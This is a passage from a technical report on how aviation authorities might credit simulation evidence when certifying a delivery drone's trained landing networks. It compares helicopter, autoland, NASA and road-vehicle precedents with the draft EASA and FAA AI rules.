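An assessor may have reasons for confidence besides flight results, such as a careful development process. Bayesian statistics can combine this confidence with test results, but the assessor must normally assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a conservative version that needs only a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

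Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and must now be assessed for summer. In their example, if the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence in the safety claim from 84 to 90 per cent. More winter driving adds little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit the gain.

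For a simulator, the equivalent belief is that real landings are no more dangerous than simulated ones. An authority would have little reason to accept this, because real drones did worse than simulated ones in the tests by Coursey and colleagues and in the AERPAW contest.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, address retraining with a method called Dejavu. It tests a new network on flights that a safe older one has already made, before the new one controls a real aircraft. If the older network chooses its commands partly at random, some of its flights will resemble what the new network would have done. Dejavu gives those flights more weight:

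weight = product over all steps of P(new network gives this command) / P(old network gives this command)

The simulator serves only to train the new network, so a poor simulator increases the number of real flights needed but does not weaken the guarantee.

The weights can become very large. If the new network is 10 per cent more likely to give each of 100 commands, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, and its guarantee assumes that they never exceed the cap. With a cap of 10, n safe flights by the old network would at best limit the new one's failure rate to about 30/n, ten times the usual bound. The method suits small updates to the descent network, if the maker is willing to let a certified network act partly at random near the ground.

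Dejavu also limits the total risk of approving an unsafe network over repeated updates. If every test had a 5 per cent chance of approving an unsafe network, a long series of updates would probably lead to at least one such approval. The simplest version therefore assigns half of a fixed total risk to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on, so the sum never exceeds the total.

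### Validation metrics and equivalence tests

A validation metric quantifies the difference between simulated and measured results. One common metric, which Keane and colleagues used for the British airspace twin, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the landing example, this gap is 15 percentage points and occurs at an error of 76 cm, far below the 2 m limit. At the limit, the gap is only 0.02 percentage points, although the failure rates differ by a factor of 800. Another metric is the area between the two curves, which is 12 cm in this example. It is easy to interpret but also mostly reflects ordinary landings. To support a claim about rare failures, a maker should therefore also compare the largest errors.

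An ordinary significance test assumes that simulation and reality do not differ, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, there may be no difference, or there may have been too few flights to detect one. An equivalence test instead requires the maker to state the largest difference it can tolerate, and then to show that the true difference is smaller. In the usual version, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie within the tolerance.

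Serpiva, Lykov and colleagues (2025), in *FlightDiffusion*, treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equivalence. Their system steers a drone along paths taken from AI-generated video. The drone attempted each of nine manoeuvres 20 times in simulation and 20 times in reality, and succeeded in 62.8 per cent of the simulated attempts and 61.7 per cent of the real ones. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.758, well above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the team called the two performances "statistically equivalent". But the paper does not state how large a difference between them would be tolerable. The published test result implies a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 5 points worse in simulation to 8 points better. The data would therefore pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 8 points but fail one with a tolerance of 5.

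A second test in the paper, an analysis of variance, should have given the same p-value but gave 0.541. It also lists 16 degrees of freedom for error where this design has 8, so at least one of the calculations must be wrong. Neither test showed a significant difference.

The average over nine manoeuvres is also a poor guide to any one of them. With 20 attempts in each setting, the difference for landing alone would be uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. For a failure rate of one in 30 million, a useful tolerance would have to be smaller than that rate, and an equivalence test on pass-or-fail results would again take tens of millions of flights.

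Automated driving has the same problem. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, chosen from 4,195 publications. About 76 per cent of them try to reduce the gap, and 94 per cent describe a way to measure it or validate the improvement. But only 61 studies, about a quarter, use measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even these studies do not necessarily show which differences between simulation and reality change whether a system passes a test.

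## Where authorities already accept simulation for conventional aircraft

Authorities accept simulated evidence for some requirements on conventional aircraft, although nobody has flown the tens of millions of paired flights that a pass-or-fail comparison would require. Most of these requirements concern quantities engineers can measure on every flight, such as the touchdown point or remaining pedal travel. The manufacturer also knows the equations behind the result, so a few flights can confirm more than they otherwise could.

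### The American flight test guide

The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), known as AC 25-7D, sets out the conditions for using simulation to certify large aeroplanes. The FAA prefers flight tests, but a manufacturer may propose simulation if a flight would be too dangerous or the right conditions too hard to find, as with a system failure in a strong crosswind. Simulation can also extend a broad flight test programme, or show that a manoeuvre works for a range of pilots.

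The simulator must suit the task, and flight data must support its use for the conditions of interest. The data need not come from exactly those conditions, since they may be simulated because they are difficult to fly in. If a pilot's reactions affect the outcome, a human pilot must fly the simulator.

The FAA also expects a better simulator when the aircraft is closer to failing the requirement, unless the simulation errs on the safe side. A possible error of 5 percentage points in a simulator's estimate of the rudder an aeroplane needs in a crosswind is harmless if the aeroplane needs 60 per cent of the available travel, but not if it needs 97 per cent. Van 't Hoff, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Guidelines for a Requirements-Based Approach to Certification by Simulation for Rotorcraft*, note that simulation may sometimes be the only evidence behind an airworthiness decision.

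Some extrapolation from test data is routine. In a draft of the guide's second change, the FAA mentions that an earlier edition revised its guidance on extending take-off and landing data to airports higher than the manufacturer's test sites.

### Automatic landing

An airliner's autopilot can land in fog too thick for the pilots to see the runway in time. Automatic landing is the closest accepted precedent for the delivery drone, because the manufacturer has to show that bad landings are rare. Under long-standing American and European criteria, on average no more than one landing in a million may touch down less than 60 m past the start of the runway. The same limit applies to touching down more than about 820 m past the start, and to landing with an outer wheel more than 21 m from the centre line.

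By the rule of three, showing this in flight would take 3 million landings. Manufacturers instead simulate the aircraft, its autopilot and the radio beams that guide it, drawing the wind, turbulence, weight and beam errors at random for each landing. They then land the real aircraft perhaps a hundred times and check that its touchdowns have the same average and scatter as the simulated ones.

Suppose the simulated touchdowns average 420 m past the start of the runway, with a standard deviation of 60 m. The minimum allowed distance, also 60 m, is then 6 standard deviations below the average, and on a normal distribution about one landing in a billion would fall short of it. A hundred real landings determine the average to within about 12 m and the standard deviation to within about 14 per cent. If both errors went the wrong way, the limit would still be 5.1 standard deviations away, and about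 one landing in 6 million would be short. The aircraft would still comfortably meet the requirement.

The calculation assumes the bell curve holds far beyond anything measured in flight. That assumption was also the weak point when the drone's maker extrapolated from 100 landings, but it is easier to defend for a conventional autopilot. Engineers wrote the autopilot's control laws, so they know where its response stops being smooth, such as when the elevator reaches the end of its travel. They can include those limits in the simulation. They analyse equipment failures separately.

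### The European helicopter guidelines

European rules let a helicopter manufacturer show compliance by flight tests or by "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". The FAA counts simulation as calculation. The manufacturer Leonardo has used simulation in certifying how its AW189 lands without engine power and how its AW169 behaves when the tail rotor loses effectiveness.

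A European research project, Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS), tried to develop a general method from such individual cases, with EASA as an adviser. Padfield, van 't Hoff and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*, first ask how much influence the simulation will have on the authority's decision. They define four levels:

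- **De-risking:** the manufacturer uses the simulator to rehearse flight tests and find hazards, and receives no certification credit.
- **Critical-point analysis:** the manufacturer simulates the whole range of conditions to find the worst ones, then tests those in flight.
- **Partial credit:** simulation replaces flight tests for part of a requirement, such as half of the range of speeds and altitudes.
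- **Full credit:** simulation replaces all the certification flights for one requirement.

Predictability depends on how far the simulation goes beyond the domain of validation. Cases range from those where every simulated condition lies between conditions the manufacturer has tested in flight to those where every one lies in the domain of extrapolation. Existing guidance usually allows a manufacturer to extrapolate a helicopter's controllability to 2,000 feet above its highest test site, which counts as limited extrapolation.

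A simulation may go outside the domain of validation, but only where the model's physical approximations still hold. For example, a rotor model that leaves out blade stall may match every flight at low altitude but be wrong in thin air, where the blades do stall.

More influence and more extrapolation both call for more confidence in the result. Padfield and colleagues give this example:

| Use of the simulation | No extrapolation | Limited extrapolation | Extensive extrapolation | Extrapolation only |
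|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-risking | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Critical-point analysis | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Partial credit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Full credit | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |

### The confidence ratio

To turn these words into numbers, the guidelines define a confidence ratio:

CR = M / U

M is the margin between the predicted value and the limit, and U is the uncertainty of the prediction. If M/U is below 1, the uncertainty is larger than the margin, so the true value could breach the limit. Padfield and colleagues call confidence low for ratios up to 1.1, medium up to 1.25, high up to 1.4 and very high above that, but stress that these boundaries are purely illustrative.

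Van 't Hoff, White and colleagues, in *Case Studies to Illustrate the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*, provide a figure for a worked example. They studied the AW109 Trekker, a small Leonardo helicopter, hovering in a crosswind at 12,000 feet. The pilot needs the pedals to keep the nose pointing in the right direction, and thin air leaves less pedal travel in reserve. The team estimated that errors in the form of the model could shift the predicted pedal position by 4.1 per cent of its full travel. Suppose that uncertain inputs, such as the helicopter's exact weight, contribute another 2 per cent and the numerical method 3 per cent. If these errors are independent, they combine as

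U = √(4.1² + 2² + 3²) = 5.5 per cent

If the simulation predicts 7 per cent more pedal travel than required, the ratio is 7 / 5.5, or about 1.3. In the example table, that is enough for full credit with extensive extrapolation. With a margin of 5 per cent, the ratio would be 0.9. The manufacturer could then lower the permitted take-off weight, improve the model or collect more flight data.

The confidence ratio is not a failure rate. If U covers 95 per cent of the likely errors, or about two standard deviations, a ratio of 1.4 puts the limit 2.8 standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, about one such prediction in 400 would be wrong about whether the helicopter meets the requirement. That may be acceptable for pedal travel, particularly if test pilots have flown in similar conditions, but the delivery drone needs a rate of one in 30 million.

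### A rejected take-off at high altitude

When a helicopter takes off from a small helipad, the pilot may climb backwards to keep the pad in view. If one engine fails early in the climb, the pilot must land back on the pad with the remaining engine. The maximum weight at which this is possible decreases with altitude, and finding it by flight test is expensive and dangerous.

In *Case Studies to Illustrate the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*, White, Dadswell and colleagues tried to find that weight for the Trekker by simulation. Their original model underestimated the power needed to hover. They could not be certain of the cause, so they adjusted the force of the rotor's downwash on the fuselage until the model matched flight data. They then compared simulated rejected take-offs with real ones at a low-altitude test site and, without further tuning, at 9,280 feet. The errors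 followed a similar pattern at both altitudes.

A test pilot next flew the high-altitude case in a simulator at the University of Liverpool, while the team raised the simulated helicopter's mass in steps of 25 kg. At 2,505 kg, the pilot could still land within the desired limits. At 2,530 kg, the pedals reached the end of their travel and the pilot struggled to maintain rotor speed. The pilot judged that full credit was possible at 2,505 kg, and Leonardo told the team that this limit was representative of the real helicopter's certified weight.

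This is good evidence that extrapolation can work, but the team had advantages that a real applicant might lack. It had flight data from high altitude to check the model against, and it took the engines' power limits from flight tests. The team did not quantify the uncertainty of its predictions, and pilots had not yet tested likely mistakes, such as climbing too fast. The simulated helicopter also descended fast enough to risk sinking into its own downwash and losing lift, a condition the model could flag but did not simulate correctly.

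Pilots could describe what was missing from the simulator. One said the ground lacked the texture needed to control the last part of the landing, so the team added detail. In a later test, the pilot did not get the sensation of the ground rushing up and looked for other cues. A landing network might also switch to other cues if the grass looked wrong, but it could not report this to the engineers.

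### Dynamic stability

After a gust, a helicopter may swing from side to side while rolling, and certification rules for instrument flight require the swing to die down quickly enough. *Case Studies to Illustrate the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*, by Lu, Padfield and colleagues, shows why manufacturers would like to simulate this. It lists 43 combinations of speed and altitude, 27 variations of climb, sideslip and turn for each, and nine ways to load the helicopter, or 10,449 test points in all. Flying them all might take several hundred hours, while a computer could finish in hours or days. In the paper's hypothetical test plan, simulation replaces 62 per cent of the flight tests.

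The team began with the Trekker at 120 knots and 3,000 feet, with its stability system switched off. The real helicopter narrowly met the damping requirement for instrument flight, but the simulated one narrowly failed it. Increasing the model's yaw damping term by 10 per cent brought the result within the team's 10 per cent tolerance.

Lu and colleagues then applied the same correction at 10,000 feet. The simulated swing died down at about the right rate, but its frequency was too low. They could see this only because they had a flight record from that altitude. They recommend extrapolating from several validated points instead of one, and doubt that the same kind of correction would give enough confidence at 15,000 feet.

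Climbing flight was harder still, because the team had no flight data from climbs to check the model's prediction that damping would fall by half in a climb of 1,000 feet per minute. The corrected prediction barely met one of the limits, and its uncertainty range extended past that limit, so the confidence ratio was very small. There was good physical reason to expect less damping, but the predicted figure was not precise enough to certify the helicopter.

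### Where the helicopter model failed

Van 't Hoff, White and their team had less success simulating another part of the crosswind requirement, which says a helicopter must remain controllable in winds of at least 17 knots from any direction. In the simulator, a pilot could still fly the Trekker in a 40-knot wind from the left, which the team considers excessive for the real helicopter. The model did not correctly reproduce how air from the main rotor disturbs the tail rotor, so it left out handling problems that pilots encounter in flight.

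This error is more serious than the one in the damping study because it makes the helicopter look safer than it is. Van 't Hoff and colleagues conclude that modelling has to advance before simulation can fully cover this requirement. They found the model more suitable for predicting pedal travel, so the same simulator may merit credit for one part of a requirement but not another.

Padfield and colleagues write that "much remains to be done" before simulation alone can be given full credit for every flight requirement, and they expect early users to have modest aims.

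### NASA's standard

NASA wrote a standard for simulations after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. During the flight, engineers had used a program called Crater to estimate how badly a piece of foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles at launch. Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate Crater, so the engineers had little reason to trust either the program or their experience of its errors.

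NASA-STD-7009, a standard first published in 2008, requires engineers to document a simulation's limits and report its credibility to whoever makes the decision. They rate eight factors from 0 to 4, including verification, validation, the origin of the input data and the sensitivity of the results to changes in the inputs. Rating the factors separately makes it harder to overlook a lack of validation when the code is well tested. The standard sets no general pass mark, so the decision-maker has to judge whether the ratings are good enough.

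NASA also uses a scale of influence, from negligible to controlling, to determine how rigorously a project should follow the standard. Padfield and colleagues built on this idea but based their four levels on the certification credit the manufacturer wants.

### Certification by analysis in 2026

Certification by analysis means showing compliance by calculation or simulation instead of a test. In 2026 a manufacturer must still agree with the authority to use it for each requirement. The FAA's flight test guide gives general principles. The helicopter guidelines had no legal force when the RoCS team published them. The team hoped the guidelines would lead to a formal means of compliance, but noted that no generally accepted framework existed for judging the credibility of a flight simulation.

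Several organisations have worked on parts of such a framework. EASA proposed guidance on simulation for the structures of large aeroplanes in 2020, and has begun to describe how makers of electric air taxis can use piloted simulators. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a recommended practice in 2021 for manufacturers that want to replace some flight tests with modelling. It advises them to identify the main uncertainties, describe them mathematically, calculate their combined effect on the result and work out what that means for the decision. Padfield and colleagues recommend the same four steps.

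Aviation authorities have also accepted large simulation campaigns for ACAS X, whose decision table engineers can inspect. None of these precedents covers a trained network. The helicopter guidelines do not even address extrapolation by machine-learned models of the aircraft itself, because of the particular risks.

### What a trained network lacks

In the cases authorities accept, engineers know the physics that connects a tested condition to an untested one. Air is about 15 per cent thinner at 12,000 feet than at 7,000, and engineers can calculate roughly how this changes thrust, drag and damping. Nobody has an equation for the difference between an empty lawn and one with a paddling pool, so the drone's maker cannot reliably tell whether its validation data are close to the garden where it will land.

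Corrections are harder to carry over for the same reason. Lu and colleagues could link their 10 per cent change in yaw damping to the airflow around the tail, so they had reason to try it at another altitude. If the landing network missed real dummies 10 per cent more often than rendered ones, the maker could raise the simulated miss rate by 10 per cent, but it would have no reason to expect the same difference in other gardens.

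A conventional aircraft also has a fixed design, and engineers can usually trace the effects of a change. For example, they can calculate the effects of a heavier gearbox from the change in mass and centre of gravity. The drone's maker can also freeze the drone's networks for certification, but it has no comparable way to work out what retraining has changed.

The precedents therefore fit some parts of the delivery drone much better than others. The maker could use the helicopter method for the airframe, motors and battery, for instance to show that a drone with one weak motor can still stop its descent. The descent network resembles automatic landing in that the maker can measure the speed and position of every touchdown and compare the scatter with what the simulation predicted. But the network's control law comes from training, so engineers do not know in advance where its response might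 change abruptly.

The case for simulation credit is weakest for the network that picks the landing spot. It can give almost equal scores to a spot on the lawn and a spot in the road, and it does not control the margin between the drone and a child it has not detected. De-risking and critical-point analysis would still be useful, because neither requires the authority to trust the failure rate measured in simulation.

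## What simulated evidence would count for under the new AI rules

As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its general rules for trained networks. Both have published enough to show what evidence they are likely to ask for, but most of the drafts do not yet cover a drone that chooses its own landing spots.

### EASA's proposals and concept papers

Under Article 108 of the European Union's AI Act, aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA is writing these rules in two stages. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply these specifications to individual fields of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed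 in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

EASA sorts AI by how much a person is involved. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention in real time. NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2. The delivery drone is probably Level 3, because an operator who supervises many drones would step in only after an alarm. The maker could argue for Level 2 if an operator watched every landing, but the operator would have less than seven seconds to intervene as a drone descended from 20 m at 3 m/s.

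The proposal also leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The descent network learned this way, by trial and error from rewards. The landing-spot network learned from images marked with the right answers. This is supervised learning, which the proposal covers.

EASA develops its ideas in concept papers before making rules. These papers are not binding, but the agency can apply their objectives to a particular project. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA clearly has delivery drones in mind, since *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists detecting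 obstacles on a delivery pad among the uses of AI in aviation.

A maker can already apply under special conditions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only supervised learning that ends before the aircraft enters service. It also will not accept learned parts that need development assurance level A or B, the two most rigorous levels. For large aeroplanes, these levels normally apply to functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. If EASA assigned levels to the drone in the same way, neither landing network would be eligible.

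Issue 03 may relax this a little. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, describes a one-level reduction for AI that makes operations safer overall. The reduction never applies to the most catastrophic failures, so it would probably not help the drone. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for runway overrun alerts and traffic detection, neither of which requires a network to fly the aircraft.

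### The FAA's applications-first course

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) starts from individual products, setting out principles and leaving the detailed methods to be settled with applicants. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training is complete, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA will deal with learned AI first. The roadmap also recommends gaining experience in lower-risk uses, such as drones.

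The FAA and an applicant with a new technology agree on a method of compliance in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted the network's design, operational design domain, training data, training process and test results. The function needs only level D, because a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Like the ACAS Xu networks, this network replaces a conventional calculation that engineers can presumably check it against.

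In meetings with industry since then, the FAA has said it expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics that include the network's expected error, the confidence in that figure, the network's sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA wants evidence about the network as installed, and worries that the planned industry standard concentrates too much on how developers produce the network. The simulator used for training would matter most under a process-based standard, but the one used for testing would matter more if the FAA judges the finished network.

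Under Europe's standards-first approach, a maker knows in advance what to prepare, but the delivery drone has to wait until the standards cover it. Under the American approach, the maker can start negotiating now, but without knowing how much simulation the FAA will accept or whether EASA will accept the same evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that separate approvals could make the technology too expensive to certify. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing agreement under which the two authorities recognise each other's findings.

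### The industry standard and military guidance

Both authorities could eventually endorse ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing together. Their committee began work in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only supervised learning and only up to level C. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

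| Document | Status | Landing-spot network | Descent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments under review in September 2026 | Outside, if Level 3 | Outside |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed, not binding | Within its technical scope | Within its technical scope |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft | Only at level C or below | Outside |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Case by case | Case by case |

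Armed forces, which approve their own aircraft, have no ready answer either. The American handbook MIL-HDBK-516C (2014) lists airworthiness criteria and allows simulation as one way to verify many of them, but it predates learned flight control. Pentagon policy separately requires accreditation, an official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose, so accreditation for training pilots would not cover the approval of a learned agent. Military commanders can also formally accept a remaining risk for the sake of a mission, while a civil authority has much less freedom to do that on behalf of people on the ground.

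### What the objectives ask of simulated data

Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, the developer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". The objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise concern data sets, trained models and the training environment. They require data that suit the operational domain without critical gaps or biases, and this applies to both camera images and rendered images.

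In Issue 02, EASA names the completeness and representativeness of data as one of the main challenges. Data are complete if they include every relevant condition, and representative if they also reflect how often each condition occurs. Suppose the drone's maker divides wind into five bands, sun angle into four, ground surface into six, the presence of people into four and parcel weight into three. This gives 1,440 combinations, and rendering 30 landings for each gives 43,200 landings. The set is complete at that level of detail but not representative, because a calm landing on an empty lawn appears as often as one on wet paving in a strong wind with children nearby. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a research project on approving machine learning, proposes a grid for choosing methods to check both properties.

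Objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", or limits on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than it did in testing. A simple bound for n independent test cases, valid with 95 per cent confidence, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If the landing-spot network misjudges 1 per cent of 10,000 rendered gardens, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.2 per cent on its true error rate for gardens from the same renderer. The formula applies only when the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in service, so the maker needs separate evidence to extend the limit to real gardens.

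Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set to inspect, because the simulator produces new data as the network trains, and those data depend on what the network does. Once the descent network has learned to land smoothly, it rarely tilts far, so later training contains few recoveries from steep tilts. mefby reports that Issue 03 extends the demand for correctness, completeness and representativeness from data to scenarios. The maker would do well to record the heights, speeds and tilts the network encountered, as well as its starting scenarios.

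Werner and colleagues point out that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. The maker therefore has to propose its own way of validating the simulator and persuade EASA to accept it.

### What each use would require of the simulator

The requirements are lightest for a simulator used only for training. Under objective LM-03, the maker has to identify the training environment, but has to qualify it only when claiming certification credit for it. The maker could train the descent network in a crude simulator and rely on other evidence that the finished network is safe. It would still have to document how it produced each version of the network. For reinforcement learning, that means storing the simulator's code, the reward, the ranges of randomised parameters and the random seeds.

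Searching for failures also requires little of the simulator, as long as engineers confirm each failure outside it. The search can count as evidence that the maker looked for weaknesses, but not that none remain.

To cover the requirements, the simulator has to reproduce every condition in them. Suppose the drone must abort its descent if a person comes within 3 m of the landing spot. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge cases. So the drone's maker might simulate someone walking across an open lawn, someone approaching while one motor is weak, and a child half hidden by a hedge. The simulator doesn't have to reproduce how often these cases happen, but its images and physics must be valid in each of them.

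When a test is too dangerous to fly, the maker needs real data from similar conditions. It could cut a moton on a real drone above a safety net, varying the height and the parcel, and check whether the simulator predicts each fall. Simulation could then replace a real test of the same failure above a driveway, though it would have little value if the failed motor also shook the camera and the simulator left that out.

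A failure-rate claim needs all of this plus the right frequencies, and the limit on what paired flights can prove still applies. The draft standard is ambiguous about such claims. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which doesn't allow for a failure rate. But they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, and a performance threshold implies that some rate of error is tolerable.

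Approval after retraining calls for testing the old and new networks in the same simulator. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an analysis of any change to the development environment or the onboard hardware to determine which objectives the maker has to reassess. The maker could run both networks on 10,000 stored scenarios. If the old one fails in 40 and the new one in 22, the new one looks safer. But if the old network handled 12 of those 22 correctly, retraining has introduced 12 new failures, and engineers should examine them before approving the update. If the maker has also changed the simulator, it has to rerun the old network in the new simulator, or it can't tell whether the retraining or the simulator change caused the difference.

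The most ambitious use of simulation is to replace flight tests, which is equivalent to full credit in the European helicopter guidelines. For the drone, simulation is best suited to replacing repeats of a test the maker has already flown, such as a motor-failure landing with parcels of intermediate weight. None of the new AI documents establishes a general right to replace flight tests with simulation for a learned function.

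### Whether the simulator needs tool qualification

DO-330, another RTCA standard, explains how to qualify the tools used to develop and check aviation software. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most rigorous, to TQL-5. For level A flight software, a tool needs TQL-1 if it could put an error into the software and TQL-5 if it could only fail to detect one. The TQL-5 requirement rises to TQL-4 if the developer also uses the tool's results to skip other checks.

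A training simulator helps determine the parameters the drone will use in flight, so it resembles a tool that can introduce errors. Qualifying a commercial game engine to TQL-1 would be nearly impossible, because it contains millions of lines of code not written to aviation standards. Objective LM-03 avoids this problem for makers who claim no credit for training. A test simulator can at worst miss an error, and at TQL-5 its maker mainly has to show that it meets its stated requirements.

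In the same paper, EASA applies a similar principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". EASA was not writing about simulators in particular, but if it treated them the same way, a simulator used to search for failures would be exempt, since engineers check every failure it reports. A simulator used to estimate a failure rate would need qualification, because engineers cannot check 90 million successful landings.

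Tool qualification covers verification but not validation, so an authority that asked only for DO-330 qualification would miss the errors most likely to affect the result, such as unrealistic simulated wet grass. The credibility methods used for helicopters and spacecraft address these errors more directly.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

EASA wants developers to measure performance on data sets independent of the training data. With photographs, the maker can reserve some gardens for the test. In a simulator, a new random seed produces a new garden but uses the same trees, shadows and physics. For more independence, the maker can use different three-dimensional models or a separate test simulator. The runway network trained on X-Plane images did poorly on images from other programs, which supports the stricter approach.

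One argument for using a single simulator is that validation is expensive, and one well-validated simulator may be better than two that nobody has checked properly. Keane and colleagues use their British airspace twin for both training and testing, and expect regulatory requirements to depend on the application.

Even a separate test simulator stops being independent if the maker retrains the network after every failure found there. After 20 rounds, the maker has in effect trained the network on both simulators. The maker should therefore hold back some scenes for a final test, and replace them if the network fails and has to be retrained.

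### Choosing scenarios and real flights

A maker that chooses all the test scenarios may favour conditions its network already handles, even without meaning to. If the authority publishes a fixed list instead, makers can train for it. EASA encourages authorities to consider which evidence they can review themselves and which needs independent assessment, but leaves the choice of scenarios open. One solution would be for the maker and the authority to agree on the probability distribution first. After the maker had frozen the network, the authority would supply the random seed that determines the individual gardens and add some scenes of its own.

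No authority has said how many real flights it takes to validate a simulator for a learned function. The number depends on the claim the simulator is meant to support. A few dozen flights might be enough to validate the drone's simulated braking distance within a stated margin, while a pass-or-fail comparison for rare accidents would take tens of millions.

Proposed Issue 03 may offer a cheaper source of real data, because mefby says it allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather data. Suppose an operator chooses every landing spot for the fleet of 100 drones, while the network makes its own choice without controlling the drones. At three deliveries per flight hour, the network would make 876,000 choices a year. If none were dangerous, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one dangerous choice in 292,000. That is still about 100 times the SAIL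 V limit. However, each delivery would also supply a real scene to compare with a rendered copy, provided someone checked where the people and obstacles were.

The method works less well for the descent network, because its commands would have no effect on the next camera image.

### Credibility rules for automated road vehicles

Road-vehicle regulators have gone further in specifying how to judge a simulator. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use virtual tests if they show that the whole simulation toolchain is credible. The assessment covers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, has an annex with similar provisions.

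The manufacturer has to document the origin of its input data, verify the code, test how sensitive the results are to the inputs, and validate the toolchain against physical tests. It also has to state the uncertainty and the domain in which the validation holds. The amount of scrutiny depends on how much the simulation influences the safety decision and how serious an error would be. These requirements address the concerns behind tool qualification and also whether the simulation matches reality, which DO-330 does not cover.

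The EU regulation also lists traffic scenarios to consider, so the manufacturer does not choose them all. An aviation authority could likewise set a minimum list of landing scenarios, including ponds, washing lines and children approaching from behind a hedge.

The regulation does not set a single accuracy threshold for all simulators or solve the problem of rare failures. Its indicative limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, the same number as the drone's limit for catastrophic failures at SAIL V. Before they remove the driver, car makers can gather far more evidence on the road with a safety driver ready to take over, whereas the delivery drone has no room for a safety pilot.
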